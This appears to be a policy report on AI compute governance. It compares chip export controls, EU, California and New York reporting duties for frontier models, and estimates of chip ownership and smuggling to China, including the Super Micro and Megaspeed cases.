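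In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach of California's law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to verify their statements. They think much of this still depends on how the state carries out the law. Their open questions include which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

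The verification they have in mind mostly concerns safety tests and risk management, which chip and billing records could not confirm. Several contributors have since moved to the organizations involved, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so they have useful knowledge of the law but are not outside observers.

Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Among other changes, the amendments replaced a threshold based on computing spending with California's $500 million revenue threshold. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has to file under it yet. Large developers will then have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in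 the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

| Law | Compute threshold | What the government learns | Deadline for incident reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | That a model has passed the threshold; serious incidents; technical documents on request | Without undue delay | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Summaries of risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | In force |
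| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Begins January 1, 2027 |

The US government imposes no standing duty of this kind, but federal agencies can demand documents from particular companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. A subpoena can produce more detailed records than a routine report, but it binds only the companies that receive it and does not oblige them to report future incidents or training runs.

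### Which agencies may see each other's reports

Several federal agencies can already see the same chip records. Export control law allows agencies with enforcement duties to share information, and the twice-yearly chip counts were to go to more than one agency from the start. But the Commerce Department must keep license applications from the public unless it finds that releasing them serves the national interest, and California's Office of Emergency Services has no regular access to them.

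California's SB 53 allows the state to share incident reports with the federal government, the legislature and other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request.

The European Commission must keep the information it receives confidential. It may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU when this is necessary and a confidentiality agreement is in place. The AI Act therefore allows cooperation with BIS, but BIS does not automatically receive a copy of each notification.

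Suppose a US developer trains a model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP on chips that an American cloud company has just brought to Malaysia, then sells access to the model in Europe. BIS should receive a report on the chips and the European Commission should receive a notification about the model, but neither office would have both. California would receive no report on the run, because it used less than 10^26 FLOP.

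The table below lists the reporting duties at each layer. It covers only reports about chips, computing or AI models, and "none" means no general duty appears to exist.

| Layer | US federal government | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: exports | Export declarations; license applications; reports on exempt shipments to five countries | None | None | License applications to national authorities for controlled goods |
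| Chips: domestic sales | None, apart from product totals in H200-class applications | None | None | None |
| Data centers: abroad | License applications when serving certain foreign companies above 12 million TPP; chip counts from validated end users, status unclear | None | None | None |
| Data centers: at home | None; the 2024 proposals lapsed | None | None | None; energy reports only |
| Developers: large training runs | None | None | None | Notification at 10^25 FLOP |
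| Developers: incidents | None; subpoenas to particular companies | Reports within 15 days or 24 hours | Reports within 72 hours, from January 1, 2027 | Reports without undue delay |

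## Whether the reports can be matched

To compare two reports, a regulator needs a detail that appears in both, which database designers call a key. Four kinds of key could connect reports from chip sellers, data centers and developers: the unit of measurement, the item counted, the company's identity, and the date.

### Converting speed into total computation

US chip rules count speed in TPP, while the EU and California count the total operations in a training run. Converting one into the other requires the length of the run, the utilization and the number of bits in each operation:

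FLOP = aggregate TPP × 10^12 ÷ bits per operation × utilization × seconds

The November 2026 BIS rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. Running 16-bit operations at 40% utilization, those chips would need 386 days to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26.

Few developers would wait that long. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 51 million TPP, and one of 10^26 takes about 514 million, or 43 times the BIS threshold. The BIS rule would therefore easily cover a Chinese company that rented enough foreign chips for either run.

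The number format complicates the conversion. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is the same for both. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training therefore doubles the FLOP counted for the same TPP, and the 760 H100s would then reach 10^25 FLOP in about 193 days.

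Developers could supply the missing figures, but the Commission accepts two ways of estimating a training run's compute, and only one uses chips and hours. For many large language models, the other method is to multiply the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would come to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer must describe its method and give the total to two significant figures, but it could do both without mentioning chips.

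The Commission also accepts an error of up to 30%. On a 10^26 FLOP run, that is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount 9,750 H100s perform in 90 days. Even an exact chip count could not make up for an error this large. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### Chips, sites, customers and models

A seller might record 1,000 servers where the data center records 8,000 chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the new data-center rule covers US chips even after a foreign manufacturer has built them into its own product. To track chips inside those products, BIS would need a list of the chips in each server.

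Sites are harder to define. The November rule adds linked data centers together, so two buildings could count as one site for the license threshold and as two in the twice-yearly chip counts. An operator could also change the grouping by reconfiguring its network, without moving any chips. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese and other covered customers from the rest.

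It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to several customers combined. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes computing for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rented 400 H100s in one building, the first wording suggests that neither would cross the threshold, while the second suggests that they might cross it together.

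Developers report on individual models, but the EU and California differ on what counts as a new one. The EU treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the EU guidelines by the law firm Orrick, later fine-tuning by the same developer never creates a new model. California also counts later fine-tuning toward the original model's total training compute. But under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish another report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a model. Large developers explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. One European notification could therefore correspond to several Californian reports.

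The two totals may also differ. The Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data (training data written by a model), even if the developer later discards most of it. SB 53 lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications, but not synthetic data. The Commission does not count safety tests, failed experiments, the training of separate reward models, or calculations that the software repeats to save memory. A cloud provider bills for all of these, so its records should normally show more computing than the developer reports.

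The rules also differ when someone else modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes responsible for it as a provider in the EU only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The company may not know the original figure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fallback thresholds for this situation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the one for the largest models as a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is a twentieth of the threshold based on the original figure. The Commission may already have the original figure in a confidential notification that the company can't see.

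California's treatment of such a company is unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* interprets the 10^26 threshold as covering initial training and later modifications combined. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing the developer itself has used or intends to use. If a second company added 5 × 10^25 FLOP to the model in the example, it would stay below the European threshold, and a court might have to decide whether California's law applied.

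### One company under several names

For export controls, BIS considers a buyer's owners as well as the buyer named on the invoice. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains that the test for renters of computing power, which considers where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, already applied to companies that receive the chips themselves. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 because its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure whether the test still applied.

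BIS also restricts exports to companies on its Entity List. In September 2025 it published the Affiliates Rule, which extended those restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027.

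If a company on the Entity List has its headquarters outside Macau and the Group D:5 countries, neither the headquarters test nor the Entity List currently covers its unlisted subsidiaries automatically. If the suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends in January, the rule would cover any subsidiary the company owns at least half of, even if nothing about the subsidiary had changed. A database that recorded only whether each customer was restricted would then be out of date. Recording who owns how much of each customer would be safer, because BIS could apply whichever test was in force.

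California uses a third test, which counts a company's revenue toward the threshold if the company controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. In the EU, the duties fall on whoever develops a model, or has another company develop it, and sells it under their own name. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The same business could easily appear under three different names in a chip rental contract, a California filing and an EU filing.

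### When each report arrives

Some reports describe a plan and others describe a moment or an event. Exporters file their declarations shortly before shipment. The EU expects developers to estimate a model's total computation before the large pre-training run starts, so a notification may contain a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

Validated end users count their chips on February 1 and August 1. A customer could rent chips on February 10, train a model on them for 90 days and leave in May, and neither count would show it. California's public report may come months after training ended, and it must give the release date but need not give the training dates. Incident reports, if there are any, come even later.

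Differences in timing between the reports are easy to handle if each record includes the dates it covers. Without training dates, a regulator who sees a new model in September can't tell which months of chip use to look at.

### One training run in two countries

Suppose that Tarnwell, an invented Californian developer with more than $500 million in revenue, trains a model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027. It rents 65,000 H100s for 90 days from Kestrel Cloud, an invented American company. Of these chips, 39,000 are in Texas and 26,000 are in Malaysia. The Texas chips do the pre-training, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The Malaysian chips use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private synthetic data and 5 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. Tarnwell plans to sell the model in Europe.

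| When | Record | Who receives it | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Export declaration and report on a license-exempt shipment | BIS | Kestrel and 26,000 chips for Malaysia |
| February and August | Chip counts, if Kestrel is a validated end user and the duty still applies | BIS | Kestrel's chips at each facility |
| March, before pre-training | Compute notification | European Commission | Tarnwell and a planned total of 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
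| About every three months | Summary of risks from internal use | California | Tarnwell and its risk assessments |
| September | Transparency report | The public | Tarnwell, the model and its release date |
| After an incident | Incident reports | California, New York and the Commission | Tarnwell, the model and the incident |

BIS could match its own records against each other. If 26,000 chips left for Malaysia and the August count listed 25,500, BIS could ask Kestrel about the other 500. This would be the most useful comparison in the example, but it depends on Kestrel belonging to a program whose reporting duty is now uncertain.

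The Commission could also check Tarnwell's public report without an agreement to exchange data. A model above California's threshold should be far above Europe's, so if Tarnwell published the report and sold the model in Europe without notifying the Commission, someone should ask why. The check isn't conclusive, since developers can publish similar reports for smaller models, and it depends on the developer publishing honestly.

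The incident reports would share Tarnwell's name and probably a date. But California treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a theft that harmed nobody might be reported in Europe but not in California.

None of these records connects the model to the chips. BIS knows about Kestrel and the Commission knows about Tarnwell, but only the companies' rental contract names both. No general rule requires a report on the Texas chips, which do 60% of the work. If Tarnwell had a Chinese parent, a license application for the Malaysian site would probably name it as a customer. A record linking a model to its chips is therefore most likely to exist for the customers that BIS wants to restrict, and least likely for American developers.

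The numbers would conflict even if every company were honest. Tarnwell's total is 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP by the European method, but might be 1.7 × 10^26 in California if the state left out the synthetic data. Kestrel would bill about 140 million chip-hours for the work in Tarnwell's European total. If Tarnwell used another 10 million chip-hours for safety tests and failed experiments, the bill would include enough computing for an extra 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator might mistake this work, which Tarnwell had no duty to count, for an unreported run above the European threshold.

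All of this comes from the legal texts, which show what agencies could match but not whether they do. BIS staff might already call companies like Kestrel to ask about their largest tenants, or they might never compare the chip counts with the export declarations.

### Whether the definitions should differ

There are good reasons for some of these differences. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to stop companies headquartered in China and other listed countries from using American chips for models that could support military or intelligence work, so the location of a customer's headquarters is relevant. The Bureau is concerned about running such models as well as training them, and a threshold based only on training would miss part of the problem. It must also decide on a license before anyone knows how long the chips will run, which makes speed a sensible measure.

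California's SB 53 is meant to prevent a different kind of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model from San Francisco could cause that as easily as one from Shanghai, so it would make little sense to apply the law based on where a developer is headquartered. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. That requires information about models and safety practices more than a list of chips.

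These purposes justify different thresholds and different tests of who must report. They do less to justify leaving out the facts another agency would need to connect the records. BIS and California can use the same registration number for a customer even if only BIS applies a headquarters test.

The differences between California and the EU are also harder to defend, because both are concerned with dangerous capabilities. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities, so there may be no scientific reason to prefer either 10^25 or 10^26 operations as the threshold. But California and the EU should be able to agree on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data.

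### New fields and new laws

Agencies could connect many of the records by collecting a few more facts, without changing anyone's threshold.

| Missing connection | Possible remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| TPP to FLOP | Chip type, number of chips, hours, utilization and number format in the EU notification | A new data field |
| Developer to data center | Names of cloud providers and sites in the EU notification | A new data field, though developers might contest it |
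| One company to its other names | Registration number, owners and their shares in each filing | New data fields, or a change of law where a statute fixes the contents |
| European total to Californian total | Separate figures for pre-training, later training and synthetic data | A new data field in the EU; a change of law in California |
| Model to chips inside the United States | Regular reports on domestic chips and large customers | A change of law or a new federal regulation |

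Separate figures for each stage would be especially useful. Tarnwell could report 1.2 × 10^26 for pre-training, 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 for synthetic data, and each government could add up the parts its own law covers without adopting the other's definition.

The Commission could request these details by revising its guidelines. A list of chips and hours fits fairly well with the developer's existing duty to show that its model meets the threshold. The cloud provider's name fits less well, because a developer can show the size of a run without saying where it took place.

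BIS may still revise the November rule, so it could add serial numbers and the names of major tenants to the reports on exempt shipments. New fields on federal forms generally need approval from the Office of Management and Budget, because under US law people can't be penalized for ignoring an information request that lacks a valid control number from that office.

Thresholds take more work to change, although the Commission can adjust the EU's through secondary legislation. In California, the legislature would have to amend the law. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year thereafter. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. As the law stands, an outsider would need the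 developer's figures to verify this.

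## What counting chips and prosecuting smugglers has shown

No government appears to have published a comparison of chip sales with data-center inventories and training runs. The closest work is by Epoch AI, which estimates total chip sales, who owns the chips, and what large data centers contain. In September 2026 it added estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use. Companies don't have to answer its questions, so its results give some idea of how complete a count can be without mandatory reporting. Evidence about chips that went missing after sale comes from US prosecutors and journalists, who have traced part of the smuggling to China.

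### From revenue to owners

Epoch AI starts with money. NVIDIA reports its revenue every quarter, and dividing that revenue by estimated prices gives a rough number of chips. The next step is to divide the chips among buyers. NVIDIA has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, but not how much each one spends. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership figures fills the gap with analysts' estimates, press reports and the buyers' own accounts:

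company's chips ≈ all chips sold × company's share of revenue × price adjustment

The price adjustment accounts for bulk discounts. If large buyers make up half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else, the average price is 95% of the full price. A large buyer's dollar then buys about 1.06 times as many chips as the average dollar (0.95 ÷ 0.90).

Buyers' accounts can also be used to check the seller's. Analysts put Meta's share of NVIDIA's data-center revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, NVIDIA's products would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, even though AI was presumably driving that spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of the share to about 13% for 2025.

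Epoch AI equates Oracle's share of 7% to 8% with just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2025. At that rate, the correction of two percentage points for Meta moves about 130,000 H100-equivalents from one owner to another. That is enough for four training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 90 days, with about 32,500 H100s per run.

Figures from other sources differ by similar amounts. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta acquired 224,000 of NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in 2024. Meta had announced plans in January 2024 to buy 340,000 that year, but did not confirm whether it met the goal.

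The figures for CoreWeave are more reliable, because the company has disclosed both its chip count and its power capacity. It had 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later, so it added about 1,472 watts for each additional chip. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only the megawatts, from which Epoch AI estimated that about 781,000 H100-equivalents were in operation by the end of the year.

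It then tested this figure in two ways. At typical rental prices, the chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. A second calculation, based on computing power per megawatt at another large site, gave 734,000 H100-equivalents. The two estimates of CoreWeave's chips differ by only 6%, which is good for outside research, but 6% of those chips could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

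Chips waiting for electricity complicate the count further. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 70,000 more than it was running. A regulator who compared purchases with working machines would find a gap large enough for two training runs of 10^26 FLOP, even though nobody had done anything wrong. The ownership totals also leave out NVIDIA's own inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the time, or about 30% of a quarter's sales.

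Epoch AI estimates total sales first, subtracts the chips it can attribute to specific companies and puts the rest in a category called "Other", so its sales and ownership totals always match. If a seller concealed a shipment, both totals would probably be too low and no mismatch would appear. The comparisons with capital spending and electricity are closer to real reconciliation because those figures come from the buyers.

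### What the 20.2 million figure counts

Koopmanschap and Barten took the resulting totals from Epoch AI's database in 2026 and describe them as counts of chips. They give 20.2 million worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a named owner.

| Owner at the end of 2025 | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese customers, without smuggled chips | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other or unknown owners | 3.36 | 17% |
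| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

The numbers are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The figures for the named owners are also consistent with this reading. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power, or about 14.3 million. Adding xAI's 0.55 million and CoreWeave's 0.85 million gives 15.7 million.

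The number of physical chips must differ from the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and is probably smaller, because many newer chips count as more than one H100. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100-equivalents, for example, are about 520,000 chips. An inspector could not compare the 20.2 million directly with a list of serial numbers.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that Epoch AI had found the facilities that house 15% of the total. That share is older than the 20.2 million. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large US sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The same 2.5 million would be 12% of 20.2 million. (TechSpot reported the 15% as the share in hidden facilities, which is the reverse of what Epoch AI wrote.)

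The share has since risen to 44% of global AI computing power, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* in September 2026. Researchers find these sites through news reports and satellite images, then look for permits and company statements about them. To estimate a site's electricity use, they measure its cooling equipment, including the number and size of the fans. TechSpot notes that the estimate can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn.

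Public information therefore connects most of the world's AI computing power to an owner, but less than half of it to a building.

### Why 100 possible runs are not 100 hidden runs

Completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes 32,500 H100-equivalents. The 3.36 million H100-equivalents with other or unknown owners could complete about 103 such runs in that time, and the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay untraced could complete about 31.

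These are upper limits, and probably very loose ones. Owners are in the "Other" category because Epoch AI has no good public estimate of their purchases, not necessarily because they are hiding. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller AI clouds such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda in this category, along with national AI projects, research laboratories and ordinary companies. Tesla is also included, though it told investors it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training.

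To reach 103 runs, all these owners would have to sort their machines into connected groups of 32,500, stop serving users and keep every run secret.

The ceiling also covers only the untraced chips. The 15.7 million H100-equivalents with named owners could complete about 480 such runs in 90 days, and ownership figures don't show what those chips were doing.

The new estimates of developers' computing power should help with this, but they are the least precise of all. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025:

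| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 30% of the world total, for research, training and serving users. The low and high estimates for Google DeepMind alone differ by 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to complete 47 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The gap is this wide because outsiders don't know how much of Google's hardware goes to DeepMind. Google knows the share and could remove most of the uncertainty by stating it in one sentence of a report.

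The range for SpaceXAI is narrow because the company, formerly xAI, owns most of the chips it uses. Even so, Epoch AI's earlier ownership figures put it at about 550,000 H100-equivalents for the same date, 65,000 fewer than the newer estimate. The earlier figure mostly covered capacity already in operation, which may explain part of the difference.

### Estimating how many chips reached China

Smuggled chips are probably among the 3.36 million in the "Other" category of owners, since Epoch AI assumes that none passed through the largest buyers. Its median estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power, 3% of the world's and a fifth of the "Other" category.

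Epoch AI estimates this figure in two ways. One estimate covers chips diverted from the legal supply chain, and the other covers chips resold in China, where selling them is not illegal and vendors advertise fairly openly. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should be similar.

For diversion, Epoch AI collected public allegations about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up for cases that nobody had discovered:

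smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ share of smuggling detected

Values near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges imply that about 190,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China, if the allegations are accurate. Multiplying that by an accuracy of 80% and dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives roughly 610,000, a little above the published median of 530,000 for this method.

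The total depends mostly on the detection rate. At 10% it would be 1.5 million, and at 80% it would be 190,000. Epoch AI considers both rates possible, although a note to the same report gives 60% as the upper limit. The central value of 25% draws on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

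The resale method multiplies the number of vendors by what each one sells. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers imported without a vendor. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already made a similar estimate for 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and research group, extended that estimate to 2025.

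| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | H100-equivalents in 2024 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | Uses the CNAS figure | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's and CNAS's estimates of smuggling in 2024 are closer in number of chips than in computing power. Epoch AI assumed that about 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67%, with a larger share of A100s, which are older and slower. Epoch AI had the diversion cases as a second source, including two very large ones that became public later.

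The three estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modeled its resale method on CNAS's, including the assumptions about vendors. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates share the error. Epoch AI's diversion method is more independent, but two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 89% of the H100-equivalents in its list of allegations.

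### Super Micro and the dummy servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro and two other men linked to the company with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the customer from around 2024 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and the case against him remains unproven.

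If the indictment is right, Super Micro's delivery records were broadly accurate, because it did ship the servers to the Southeast Asian company, but the record that named this company as the final user was false.

The defendants then allegedly created a second false record to support the first. According to Avellar and Grunewald, they allegedly prepared for an inspection with non-working replica servers that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the visit. An inspector who compared the stickers with the seller's list would have found a match.

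This would be a common-cause failure, because people connected with the seller allegedly helped to falsify the buyer's inventory.

Public accounts don't identify which record first raised suspicion. BIS stopped Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the indictment, so someone had already noticed a problem. According to the indictment, the company could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying. Ordinary business records might have been enough to reveal this. Comparing the company's orders with its floor space or electricity supply could have exposed the mismatch without any serial numbers, and this check would have been much harder to defeat with stickers.

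It is unclear how many servers reached China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth from the spring of 2025, but says brokers diverted most of what the company ordered. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion as diverted. The full amount would be about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company with data centers in Malaysia. Bloomberg reporters, whom Epoch AI quotes, found that it had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips between 2023 and November 2025. NVIDIA had catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites and counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. The missing 50,000 were mostly from the newer Blackwell generation. Together they equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power, enough for three training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

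This is close to a real chip balance, and it shows how hard it can be to interpret a large gap. NVIDIA said in November 2025 that its inspections had found everything in the right place. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found. Under Epoch AI's model, anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips could have gone to China.

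Later reporting raised doubts about NVIDIA's figures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarizes a second Bloomberg investigation. NVIDIA had given US officials a count of its hardware partners' chip sales to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight data-center operators that NVIDIA said it had visited told Bloomberg they held no Megaspeed hardware.

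The two gaps of 50,000 may or may not involve the same chips. If NVIDIA also used the low count as its checklist, its inspectors could have found every chip on the list and still missed 50,000. Nothing published so far shows that this happened or that the error was deliberate. NVIDIA has limited knowledge of sales through other companies, so an honest mistake is plausible.

NVIDIA says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, apart from spare parts that the Commerce Department allowed, but Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips that November, worth about $787 million. Both could be true if the chips came from a partner's existing stock. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, a typical value for Blackwell chips, these chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than 90 days.

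The Malaysian records were the most useful in this case, probably because neither NVIDIA nor the US government had compiled them. But the Commerce Department's own monitoring had raised concerns first, and the department then began examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) gives the official timeline. The department asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales in May 2025, and federal agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore the next month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

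Accounts differ on what the Commerce Department did afterwards. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) describes a pause at the prosecutors' request. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, cites a New York Times report that the inquiry stopped after NVIDIA's lawyer intervened. Either way, the November 2025 imports came five months after agents inspected the company, so an open investigation did not keep new chips from arriving.

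By November 11, 2026, nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or NVIDIA. The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe* reports that prosecutors have since demanded information from NVIDIA for the Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations and are treating the company as a witness. No court has found that any of the 50,000 chips went to China. Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia fairly freely until November 2026, so Chinese customers at a Megaspeed data center would not have been evidence of smuggling.

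### What the known cases leave out

These cases are a poor guide to how often cross-checking works, because prosecutors and reporters are more likely to notice large shipments, repeated orders and companies with employees or suppliers in the United States. Most of the other cases in Epoch AI's list involve far fewer chips, and the list probably includes only a small fraction of such cases. Reporters for The New York Times found nearly 100 shops in China that claimed to sell restricted chips, and interviewed vendors from 11 of them. One vendor described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips.

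The list also misses smuggling that went undetected. If dummy servers satisfy an inspector and nobody talks, the records agree and no one reports a case. The known cases can therefore show how people falsify records, but not how often they get away with it. The list leaves out known failed attempts too, so it can't show how often sellers or customs officers stopped smuggling in time.

Recent cases are also missing because cases can take a long time to become public. BIS had stopped the Super Micro shipments long before the public learned of the case, and similar investigations may be under way now. A low number of cases for late 2025 might mean only that prosecutors haven't finished.

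A random sample would avoid most of these problems. Suppose an auditor drew 400 serial numbers from NVIDIA's sales outside the large named owners and asked to see each chip. If a fifth of those chips were in China, as Epoch AI's median implies, about 80 would be missing. The margin of error would be about four percentage points. If missing chips were about as powerful as the rest, the estimate would narrow to between 540,000 and 810,000 H100-equivalents, a range about a fifth as wide as Epoch AI's present one. The auditor would have to see each chip working, not just its serial number.

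## Where a training run can fall between the layers

The smuggling cases mostly concern false records. A regulator can also miss a training run when nobody lies, because the record that would reveal it doesn't exist or belongs to a company with no duty to share it.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using around 2,300 NVIDIA Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia to train AI systems for finance and science (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, those chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 51 days. A seller could have correctly recorded every chip as being in Indonesia without naming INF Tech, but the data center's operator presumably knew who its customer was.

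A report from the operator would close that gap. In other cases, a second layer only narrows the gap, by limiting how large a hidden run could be or by revealing some runs but not others. Sometimes the second layer has the same gap, because its records lack the same fact.

| Situation | Missing record | Effect of a second layer |
|---|---|---|
| A customer rents chips abroad | Who uses the chips | Data-center reports close the gap that chip sales leave |
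| A developer owns its data center | An independent log of use | Chip sales narrow the gap; the developer's own data-center reports share it |
| A customer divides work among several providers | A combined total | Chip sales share the gap; pooling the providers' reports narrows it |
| Sellers delivered chips before reporting began | A complete starting inventory | Data-center reports narrow the gap |
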